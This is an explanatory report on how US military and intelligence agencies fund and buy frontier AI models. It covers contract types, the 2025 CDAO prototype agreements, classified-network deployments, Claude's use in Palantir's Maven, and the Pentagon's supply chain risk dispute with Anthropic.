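# Defense and intelligence funding of frontier AI developers

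## The agencies, the developers and the kinds of money

US military and intelligence agencies have bought services from the leading American AI developers since 2024. They pay for access to the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and sometimes for versions adapted to military work. The largest buyer is the Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon), which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. Only part of the spending is public. It's also unclear whether the money helps the companies build more capable models sooner, or mostly affects which products they make for the government and what they let the government do with them.

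### What a frontier developer spends money on

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The four that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The research group Epoch AI uses a similar test for its database of AI companies, focusing on firms that treat training their own models as a core part of the business. A contractor such as Palantir, which runs other companies' models inside its military software, is therefore not a frontier developer, though soldiers often get access to models through such contractors.

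Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. This takes large numbers of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and a great deal of electricity. Using the finished model to answer customers' questions, called inference, takes the same sort of chips. The industry calls all this capacity "compute."

Compute is most of the bill. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. Of this, $4.1 billion went to compute for research and training, $2.7 billion to compute for serving customers, and roughly $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. The estimate rests on press reports of the company's own projections near the end of the year, so the split is approximate. The totals have since grown very quickly. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, according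 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone it was nearly $10 billion, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, by the count in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI is on a similar path. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, as Epoch AI recounts. OpenAI also expects its data centers to draw more than ten gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one.)

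Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the two developers pay for chips and electricity largely through rent. Google owns most of its data centers, and xAI has built its own.

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes up only a minority of research compute, as Epoch AI found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Much of the rest goes to experiments. Even if a customer paid for a whole final training run, the developer would still have to cover most of its research bill.

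### The buyers

- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the Pentagon's central office for adopting AI.
- The military services (Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) buy AI tools for their own units from their own budgets.
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky, long-range research for the Pentagon.
- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does much the same for the intelligence agencies.
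- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits foreign sources and writes analysis for the president and other senior officials.
- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyzes satellite imagery and makes maps.
- In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit investment firm, founded in 1999 with the CIA's backing, that puts government money into young technology companies.

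CDAO has been the most visible of these. In July 2025 it awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). By then, the military services had adopted generative AI to varying degrees, for tasks from technical support to finding files.

The most visible funding isn't necessarily the largest. The NSA and the NGA belong to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, and the government publishes only total figures for intelligence spending. An NSA subscription to a frontier model may never appear in a public contract database. Any total built from public records is a lower bound, and nobody outside the government can say with confidence how far it falls below the true figure.

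### Four kinds of money

These agencies pay AI companies under different legal authorities. The U.S. Code (2021) has separate sections for research agreements, prototypes, experimental purchases, research grants and prizes. Four kinds of payment cover nearly everything relevant to what defense money does: research grants, prototype contracts, purchases of finished services, and equity investments. They differ in who owns the result and whether the money can pay for training a general model.

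A research grant covers the costs of a research project that a university or company has proposed to an agency with a budget. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the recipient can usually keep the patents on its inventions, while the government gets a free license to use them. Agencies often fund companies' research through contracts instead, with much the same patent rules. Grant money could pay for training a general model only if the agency had approved a project to train one. That is possible in principle, but a typical grant is worth a few million dollars at most, far less than frontier training costs.

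For AI, the Pentagon often uses prototype agreements, which pay a company to build something and show that it works. It signs them under "other transaction" authority, which exempts them from most ordinary procurement rules. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* uses "prototype" broadly, to include any "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes," so trying an existing chatbot on a supply problem can qualify.

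Officials may use this authority only if the project meets one of several conditions. For example, the participants include a "nontraditional" defense contractor, roughly a company without recent work under the Pentagon's full cost-accounting rules, or sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost. Above $100 million, a senior contracting official must justify the choice in writing, and above $500 million the Pentagon must also notify Congress 30 days ahead. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can award a production contract without a new competition, so a small pilot can be worth much more to a developer than its price.

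The prototype statute has no rule about who owns the result, so the government and the developer have to settle ownership in each agreement. The statute covers model training only if the project is directly relevant to making Pentagon personnel more effective or to improving military systems. Adapting a model to a defense task clearly qualifies. The wording doesn't exclude training a general model from scratch, but an official would have to explain why a model meant for everyone counts as a defense prototype.

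When an agency buys a finished service, it gets access for a period, much like any other subscriber, and the developer keeps the model. The contract doesn't set aside money for training, but the developer can spend whatever is left after its costs as it likes. According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and spent $2.7 billion of it on the compute to serve customers, a margin of 40%. At that margin, a $10 million purchase would leave about $4 million for research, salaries and everything else. The margin on government work may well be different, since secure installations cost more to run.

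An equity investor gets a share of the company but no title to the technology. It may negotiate a separate agreement for early access or custom work. The cash goes into the company's general funds, and management can spend all of it on training. Equity carries the fewest restrictions on use of the four kinds of money. But a defense investor has to compete with private ones, and a company that can raise billions elsewhere has little need for a few million from In-Q-Tel.

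### Ceiling, obligation and outlay

News reports usually give a contract's ceiling, the most that the government may pay under it. What the developer actually receives depends on the federal budget process, which the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) describes in detail. Congress first grants budget authority, which is permission to commit money for a stated purpose. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, then releases that authority to the agencies in portions. When an agency signs a binding order, it records an obligation, which is money that the government now legally owes or will owe. When it pays the bill, it records an outlay. An agency may not obligate more than Congress has provided, but it can sign a contract with a ceiling far above that amount, because the ceiling does not commit the government to spend anything.

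A hypothetical contract shows how far apart the ceiling, the amount obligated and the amount paid can be. Suppose an Army office signs a two-year prototype agreement with an AI developer, with a ceiling of $80 million. At signing, it orders one pilot, a tool for planning spare-parts deliveries, and obligates $10 million. By the end of the first year, the developer has finished most of the work and the Army has paid $7 million. The pilot goes well enough that the Army orders a second one in year two for $15 million, but it then loses interest and the agreement ends.

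| Point in time | Ceiling | Obligated so far | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | $80 million | $10 million | $0 |
| End of year one | $80 million | $10 million | $7 million |
| End of year two | $80 million | $25 million | $21 million |
| After the last invoices | $80 million | $25 million | $25 million |

Journalists would have reported $80 million on the day of signing. The developer received $25 million, or about $12.5 million per year of work, and the Army never committed the other $55 million. The two sides can also amend an agreement to raise its ceiling.

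Outlays are the best measure of what a developer gained, and obligations are the next best. Ceilings still have some use as evidence of expectations. A company that hopes to collect the full $80 million may spend money on engineers and secure facilities before it knows whether the orders will arrive.

### Added resources or steering

There are two main hypotheses about how defense money affects frontier developers. The resource hypothesis is that it speeds up the development of more capable models by giving developers more to spend. The steering hypothesis is that it has little effect on the pace of development and mainly influences which applications developers build and which uses they permit.

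The defense share is the obvious test of the resource hypothesis. It is a developer's annual revenue from defense and intelligence agencies divided by its total annual resources, including what it raises from investors. A share of a fifth would be strong evidence that the money matters. If the share were half a percent, the hypothesis would need other support, such as evidence that agencies paid when private investors would not, or that public spending on research caused private firms to spend more of their own, which is called crowding in. Crowding out is the reverse, as when a defense project takes engineers away from general research. A developer that lost its defense work and kept growing at about the same rate would be evidence against the hypothesis.

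Besides money, the Pentagon could give developers test datasets for military tasks and briefings on military missions under the 2025 agreements, according to contract papers that reporters obtained through a lawsuit and described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). This material would support the resource hypothesis if it improved a developer's general models, but it would be a form of steering if it only improved tools for the military.

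The best evidence of steering would be a change that a developer made for a defense customer and would not have made otherwise. One example is a defense-specific model, a version of a general model with further training, different settings or different refusal behavior for military or intelligence users. A developer might also move engineers to military projects, or loosen its usage rules around the time it signs a contract. Contract language alone is weaker evidence. The Intercept found that all four 2025 agreements include a hope for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models," but that wording doesn't establish that anyone changed a model because of it. Some changes also have other explanations. Banks and hospitals want models that run on closed networks too, and a company can rethink its rules on military use for reasons unrelated to a sale.

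The Pentagon can also pressure developers without paying them. It can issue a supply chain risk designation, a legal finding that bars a supplier's products from defense systems and from contractors' defense work. A developer that changed its terms to avoid a designation would be responding partly to the prospect of losing the Pentagon as a customer and partly to a legal threat that could scare off other customers. Only the first is an effect of defense money, and the two will often be hard to tell apart.

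The two hypotheses can both be true. Defense agencies were the main customers for early computers and chips during the Cold War, and they may well have both enlarged and directed those industries. A given contract might also fit neither hypothesis, if the sum is small and the military uses the same product as everyone else.

In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses, and in February 2025 Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. CDAO announced its agreements with four developers on July 14, 2025, and the Pentagon opened its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, that December. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into AI contracts; Anthropic refused it on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth formally found the company to be a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit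 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). OpenAI's amended contract is dated February 27. On May 1 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks; *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists them. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August. On September 10 a senior Pentagon official said the move of classified work off Anthropic's models was about 90% complete, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). An appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a public stock sale on October 26. It also asked the appeals court to reconsider, sometime between the September ruling and early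 December 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

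## How the $200 million prototype agreements work

The Pentagon's best-documented deals with frontier developers are the four agreements that CDAO signed in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's took effect on June 16, and those of Anthropic, Google and xAI took effect on July 15. CDAO obligated just under $2 million on each agreement at signing, against a ceiling of $200 million.

### From solicitation to production contract

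All four agreements rest on section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the "other transaction" authority for prototypes. To use it, officials had to show that each deal met one of the statute's conditions. In the federal spending records that the data company HigherGov republishes, all four qualify through significant participation by a nontraditional contractor. The legal test for that label concerns accounting rules, and a company that sells the military ordinary commercial products may never come under the full set of those rules, however long it has been selling. Google can therefore count as nontraditional even though Kelly (2025), a vice president at its public-sector arm, wrote that the award built on a "long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon."

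Each $200 million agreement was below the threshold for notifying Congress, but a single $800 million agreement with all four companies would have exceeded it.

CDAO chose the companies through a program solicitation, which is a public call for proposals. The records class this as full and open competition but don't give the number of bidders. CDAO (2025) said that it had used its own purchasing authority, and it presented the awards as proof that the Pentagon can buy technology as fast as it develops. Classing the awards as competitive keeps open the possibility of a production contract without a new competition.

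The Pentagon describes each deal in its contract notices as a "fixed amount" agreement. Under such an agreement, the government normally pays a set price for agreed work, so the company keeps the difference if the work costs less and absorbs the loss if it costs more. Neither the notices nor the spending records include a payment schedule, so outsiders can't tell what a developer has to deliver before each payment.

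The published dates for the agreements conflict. Anthropic announced a two-year deal, and its spending record runs to July 14, 2027. But the Pentagon estimated in its notices that the work would finish in July 2026, and OpenAI's record originally ended in June 2026, before officials extended it by a year. One plausible explanation is that the first year is firm and the second is at the Pentagon's option. An option lets the Pentagon order more work on terms already agreed, but doesn't oblige it to. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* reported that the companies would get the full $800 million only if CDAO exercised every option on all four agreements. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* described a somewhat different arrangement, in which the four would compete for individual orders. Under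 either arrangement, CDAO has to make a further decision before a company earns much more than its first $2 million.

That first payment seems to have gone mostly toward planning. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened one of its lawsuits over the supply chain risk designation, the company agreed to help the Pentagon find and develop uses for its Claude models and "eventually" to design a prototype service only for the Pentagon. Anthropic described its work under the agreement as scoping possible uses, and said officials had told it that Claude was the best choice for some of them.

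To allow wider use of OpenAI's services, the Pentagon amended its existing agreement with the company, a shorter path than a production contract. The February 27, 2026 version permits use across classified networks, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI therefore seems to have gone from a pilot to permission for wide deployment without a separate production award. Google and xAI also made follow-up deals for classified networks, but it isn't public whether officials used the route to a production contract for those.

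### What CDAO has committed so far

| Developer | Start | Recorded end | Ceiling | Obligated at signing | Latest public total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 16, 2025 | June 15, 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | July 15, 2025 | July 14, 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (August 2025) |
| Google | July 15, 2025 | July 14, 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (August 2025) |
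| xAI | July 15, 2025 | July 14, 2027 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (August 2025) |

Together these come to about $8 million against combined ceilings of $800 million. The xAI row is an inference, because the company's name doesn't appear in the record. HigherGov lists the fourth agreement under a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, with the same sum and dates as Anthropic's. CDAO named four winners, and the other three have agreements in their own names, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI signed.

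OpenAI's record is the most useful because it is the most recent. HigherGov shows that by March 31, 2026, when an official last changed the record, the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year and raised the potential value from $1,999,998 to $1,999,999. If CDAO had been committing the $200 million evenly over two years, it would have committed about $79 million by then. The last change also came a month after the amendment for classified networks. At the time of the award, Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted the OpenAI project, which was supposed to finish in about thirteen months, with the Pentagon's usual big technology contracts, which spread their headline sums over many years. The public record so far does not support that contrast.

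The one-dollar increase also calls for some caution. The "potential value" in the record is clearly not the ceiling in the Pentagon's notice, so officials may not have entered the options. The Pentagon could also have paid for the classified work under another contract, perhaps a secret one. No obligation figures from after August 2025 are public for Anthropic, Google or xAI, and the Pentagon has since canceled Anthropic's agreement. Outlays on the four agreements are not public, nor is the price of OpenAI's February amendment.

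Federal agencies usually commit much less to AI contracts than the contracts' potential value. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* found that agencies across the government had obligated $7.2 billion on AI contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion, or about 8%. The gap is wider for CDAO's four agreements, where known obligations are 1% of the potential value.

Like CDAO, US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, buys directly from developers. In October 2025 it signed a one-year "other transaction" agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training," which apparently means lessons for staff rather than training a model. According to HigherGov, Cyber Command obligated the full $3.5 million at once. That is more than CDAO had committed to OpenAI by spring 2026 under its agreement with a $200 million ceiling.

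### The released contract papers

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the four agreements and their amendments with help from a legal group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and reported on them in September 2026. The government had blacked out much of the text. The reporters had asked only for final, signed documents, but the Pentagon and OpenAI later said that some of OpenAI's papers, including a disputed clause on how rarely its models should refuse requests, were drafts released by mistake. The papers are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but, at least for OpenAI, less certain evidence of what the company accepted.

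All four agreements include a section on sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon may give developers test datasets, which are sets of problems with known answers. If CDAO gave a developer a few thousand past supply requests along with the right shipments, for example, the company's engineers could see where their model goes wrong and train it on similar problems. The Pentagon may also brief developers on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies," and may tell them about its plans for adopting AI. A company without an agreement would have a hard time getting any of this. However, the agreements permit the Pentagon to share this information without requiring it to, and it isn't public which datasets, if any, it has shared.

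In return, the developers brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, how other customers use them, and where they expect the technology to go. They comment on the Pentagon's strategy for frontier AI as well. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on how to use it responsibly. Officials have good reason to want this advice, since few people in government have worked on frontier models, but it means the developers are advising a customer on how much of their product to adopt.

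Engineers and policy specialists from the four companies also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented situation and decide at each stage what they would do. For example, a supply officer and a developer's engineer might work out what happens when an AI agent sends fuel to the wrong base during a war. These exercises cost very little and could teach both sides where a model is likely to fail before anyone relies on it.

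The companies also predict what dangers their next models could bring, so that new abilities don't take the Pentagon by surprise. The reason given in the contracts is that the developers have a clear view of what is coming. That's probably right, since they work with new models before anyone else does. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. In her view, their forecasts so far have rested on little evidence and have favored risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She would prefer independent assessments. The Pentagon could use the developers' early warnings and still have someone else check them.

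Later versions of the contracts add deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's version of February 27 provides for company engineers to work inside military units, and it has a section titled "System Oversight" with every word blacked out. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this difference may not be significant because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts when it published.

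### Near-free offers and sales through other companies

Federal offices can use frontier models without going through CDAO. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates prices that other agencies can use. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Nine days later it announced a package of deeply discounted AI and cloud services from Google, and in September it added xAI's Grok models at 42 cents per organization. OpenAI also had a government-wide arrangement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*, and xAI promised engineers to help agencies set up its product.

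Developers lose money on these deals, which are priced at a dollar or less, because every answer uses compute. The companies presumably hope that agencies will come to depend on the products and pay a normal price later. Until then, revenue doesn't reflect how much agencies use the products. If a hundred thousand employees used Claude every day under a $1 deal, Anthropic would earn one dollar and pay a large computing bill.

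It's unclear how much of this use is military. In Anthropic's lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the company's GSA deal as covering civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. But CDAO said in July 2025 that the Pentagon was working with GSA to bring AI to the federal government and combine agencies' buying power. GSA ended Anthropic's deal in early 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology.

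Sales through other companies are a bigger obstacle to measuring defense revenue. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, but Anthropic's first direct agreement with CDAO came in July 2025. Until then, the company relied on partners. It announced an arrangement with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business in November 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partners' platforms. Defense contractors also built Claude into their own products.

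The other developers have similar channels. By mid-2025 Microsoft had approval to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud at the highest classification level. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, OpenAI later changed its agreement with Microsoft so that it could also sell to national security customers through rival clouds, and then made a deal with Amazon. When CDAO announced the four agreements, it also listed several places where military staff could already find commercial models, including an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage, a service offering models from many companies; the Pentagon's Advana data platform; and Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and operations. The Pentagon's newer GenAI.mil portal started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise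 genAI portal*).

Suppose an Army command pays a software contractor $20 million for a planning system. The contractor rents computing from a cloud company, and $1 million of that bill is for planners' queries to Claude. The cloud company keeps part of the $1 million and passes the rest to Anthropic. The public record has one entry, for $20 million, under the contractor's name. Searching only for contracts with Anthropic would miss Anthropic's revenue from the order, and counting the full $20 million would overstate it at least twentyfold.

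In August 2025, a Navy command ordered up to $6.8 million of "enterprise cloud offerings" from Google over three years and four months, according to HigherGov. That is more than three times what CDAO had obligated to Google. The description names no AI model, so the order could include a lot of Gemini, or it could be for storage and ordinary office software.

Anthropic's lawsuit gives a rough idea of how much the direct contracts leave out. The company estimated that if it could no longer do business with federal agencies and defense contractors, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from contractors and other clients with Pentagon ties, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars." Much of that loss would be ordinary business from companies that also hold military contracts, so the estimate doesn't measure defense revenue, and Anthropic had an obvious interest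 in stressing the damage. Still, the company believed that billions depended on its wider ties to the government and the defense industry, compared with the about $2 million that public records show CDAO had obligated to it.

### Software purchase or joint development

It matters for the steering hypothesis whether the four agreements are ordinary software purchases or a form of joint development, because a developer has more reason to change a product it is building with the military.

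A fair amount of evidence supports reading the agreements as purchases. CDAO called its approach "commercial-first," and Breaking Defense described the money as going to widely available technology rather than custom military research. Spending records list the agreements under product code DA10, the government's category for business software delivered as a service. Evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit also describes an arm's-length sale, in which the company hands its model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and Pentagon staff and cloud companies test it before use. After that, Anthropic can't see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down. A company developing a system jointly with its customer would normally want to see how people use it.

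Several details suggest that the agreements fund joint development. CDAO paid from the Pentagon's research and development funds, and Anthropic's agreement described a future service designed only for the Pentagon. The information-sharing terms would also give developers material for repeatedly refining models, which is a goal of the contracts. OpenAI's later papers add a deliverable for testing and refining models for national security, in addition to the engineers in military units. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies the military use of machine learning, told The Intercept that the papers show the companies working far more closely with the Pentagon on AI development than outsiders had understood.

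The research label is weaker evidence than it looks, because a trial of an existing product can count as a prototype. The label may therefore reflect the legal route used for the agreement more than the work itself. The information-sharing terms are stronger evidence, because a customer buying office software doesn't usually brief the vendor on its secret operations so that the vendor can plan its next product.

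The agreement would look like joint development if the Pentagon got lasting rights to an adapted model, and like a purchase if it got only a fixed-term license. The Intercept's reports don't describe these ownership terms. Such terms seem to be disputed in the wider market, since Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes growing tension in late 2025 between the Pentagon and AI developers over intellectual property and the permitted scope of use.

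CDAO first funded the agreements at about $2 million each, and at that level they look most like paid consultations with an option to buy software. That sum could cover a small team of engineers for a year, but it couldn't pay for developing a frontier model. OpenAI's agreement as amended in February 2026 is closer to joint development, because company engineers can work alongside military users and take what they learn back to OpenAI. The February 27 version still contains the section on refining models, but the government blacked out its entire text.

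## How commercial models reach classified networks

Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so their users can't log in to a developer's ordinary service. After a developer signs an agreement, someone still has to install a copy of the model on approved computers inside the network, and someone has to pay for those computers. How the companies and agencies divide the work and cost affects how much of the money reaches the developer and how hard it is for the Pentagon to switch to another developer.

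### Security levels and approval

The Pentagon grades cloud services by "impact level," or IL, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL5 is the highest level for unclassified data, as Vincent explains. IL6 covers secret data. IL7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

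| Level | Data | Known frontier models or suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| IL5 | Sensitive but unclassified | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil |
| IL6 | Secret | Claude in Palantir's software from 2024; eight companies cleared in May 2026 |
| IL7 | Top secret and above | OpenAI's models on Microsoft's top secret cloud; the same eight companies |

A cloud service usually needs two approvals. First, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, checks the service against security requirements and authorizes it for a given security level. Then the official responsible for a particular military system decides whether to accept the remaining risk and allow the service to be used. Intelligence agencies have their own officials for this second decision. A model that runs inside an approved cloud can rely on much of the cloud company's existing security, such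 as its guards, encryption and staff checks, which gives developers a strong reason to go through a company that already has approval.

These reviews are mainly about security. A model can pass them and still give poor answers about, say, enemy troop movements.

### From the data center to the secret network

A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Files normally enter a classified network through a device that lets data in but not out, or on a drive that a person with a security clearance carries in after it has been scanned for malicious code. The exact procedure for frontier models isn't public.

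A model on a classified network needs the same kind of specialized chips as it does outside. Amazon opened a cloud region for top secret work in 2014, under a contract with the CIA, and another for secret work in 2017. These regions are data centers with their own networks and staff with security clearances. Microsoft has built similar ones, and Google sells a version of its cloud that can run on racks in a customer's building.

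| Step | Who owns the hardware | Who pays for the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Training the general model | Cloud companies for OpenAI and Anthropic; Google and xAI mostly own theirs | The developer |
| Building the isolated region | Usually a cloud company | The cloud company at first; it recovers the cost through its prices |
| Testing the model inside the network | Usually the same cloud company | The agency, the contractor or the developer; the split isn't public |
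| Answering users' questions | Usually the same cloud company | The agency, directly or through a contractor's bill |
| Running safety filters and installing updates | Usually the same cloud company | Depends on the contract, and the terms are mostly secret |

The agency's usage charges normally begin only when people start asking the model questions, and part of its bill pays for the cloud company's chips. Those chips probably cost more per answer than ordinary ones, because outside customers can't reach them and the cloud company can't rent them out while military users are asleep.

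Once the model is running, the developer may have very little involvement with it. In a sworn declaration for Anthropic in its lawsuit, Ramasamy said the company can't watch or change Claude after handing it over because the model runs on an "air-gapped" system, one with no outside connection, that a contractor manages. According to AIChief's summary of the declaration, a new version goes in only if the Pentagon approves and installs it. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government conceded in court that it had no evidence the company could update Claude without the Pentagon's consent, though it said an audit was under way.

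OpenAI describes a more active role for itself in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It says it will run its own "safety stack" (the filters and checks around the model), update the classifiers (programs that look for forbidden uses), and send engineers with security clearances to help the government. It also says it will supply its models only through the cloud, so they won't run on hardware such as a drone's onboard computer.

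OpenAI says this setup lets it verify independently that the Pentagon is respecting the company's limits. To do that on a closed network, its cleared staff would presumably need to see at least some records of what the filters caught. The company doesn't say who keeps those records, for how long, or whether its staff can read ordinary conversations. It also doesn't say how long the government takes to approve a new filter. The protection would be much weaker if each change took three months to install than if OpenAI could make it overnight.

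The handling of logs also matters for the resource hypothesis. On a consumer service, a developer can study how people use its model and, depending on its privacy terms, train on some of their conversations. On a network like the one Ramasamy described, the developer gets no such data unless the customer chooses to share it. A million classified questions to Claude would bring Anthropic some revenue but almost no data for improving its next model.

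### The 2024 deployments

Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a top secret cloud for US intelligence agencies, after about 18 months of work. The model could read files but couldn't learn from them or reach the internet. Roughly 10,000 people could in theory have access, though the model still needed testing and accreditation. Microsoft already had a top secret cloud and a license to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI didn't have to build a classified business of its own.

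In November of that year, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced a similar division of labor at the secret level. Anthropic supplied Claude, Amazon supplied the cloud, and Palantir offered the model inside its own accredited software. Analysts who already used Palantir's software could try Claude without their agency signing a new contract with Anthropic, and Anthropic avoided most of the expense of getting approved.

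Anthropic and Microsoft have both claimed to be early, and their claims are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. He also claimed firsts for the company at the national laboratories and in custom national security models. The claim about classified networks may be true if it counts only developers that deployed their own models, since Microsoft, not OpenAI, deployed GPT-4. In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic went further and said that Claude was "reportedly" the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI's models had approval at the highest level through Microsoft by then, so this could be true only if the Pentagon itself wasn't using them there, which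 outsiders can't check.

### Claude inside Maven

The most important known use of Claude on a classified network was in Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and other data so commanders can find targets and plan operations. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used AI to spot objects in drone footage. Language models are one of many kinds of software in Maven. They let an officer ask a question in plain English, such as which reports mention a certain airfield, and get a summary.

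During the 2026 war with Iran, Maven used an embedded Claude model while providing real-time targeting and target prioritization, according to Washington Post sources cited in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The Pentagon had already moved to blacklist Anthropic by then.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If each planner worked ten eight-hour days, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. These figures come from the company that sells the system. They cover all of Maven, so they don't show how much a frontier model adds. Sankar also denied that AI picks the targets. Even if people make every final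 choice, a system that ranks targets affects which ones they look at first.

The Pentagon raised the ceiling of its main Maven contract with Palantir to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. As with other sales through contractors, Anthropic's share isn't public, and it could easily be a small fraction of the total.

By early 2026, defense leaders saw the military's reliance on Claude as a problem. According to the headline of Ma's *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, recalled a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how indispensable Anthropic was and saw the risk of losing access. Michael later told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any developer might fall behind its rivals.

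### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI, and it added Oracle a few hours later. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (through xAI) train frontier models, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply the clouds. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI runs on and publishes the Nemotron models. Reflection is an Nvidia-backed startup. In July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection when the company hadn't yet publicly released a model.

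Including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was new for the Pentagon. The department can install such a model without the developer's help and keep it indefinitely. The developer may earn nothing from this use, though Nvidia would still benefit if someone bought its chips to run the model.

The announcement gives few details about money. According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the eight companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products at IL6 and IL7. Taken literally, this wording means the companies would bear at least some of the cost of deployment. Breaking Defense noted that the Pentagon hadn't said when the models would be available or how much, "if anything," it was paying. Some of the companies already had contracts, and others were still working out the details.

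So May 1 marked permission to supply models more than their actual delivery. Warren complained that neither Congress nor the public had received any meaningful detail about the contracts, except that they allow "lawful operational use." Warren's letter asked for the full text, whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms, and what the Pentagon does to compare the accuracy of different models for a given task. The answer to the last question would be especially useful because several companies can now offer a model for the same job.

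### Intelligence agencies' clouds

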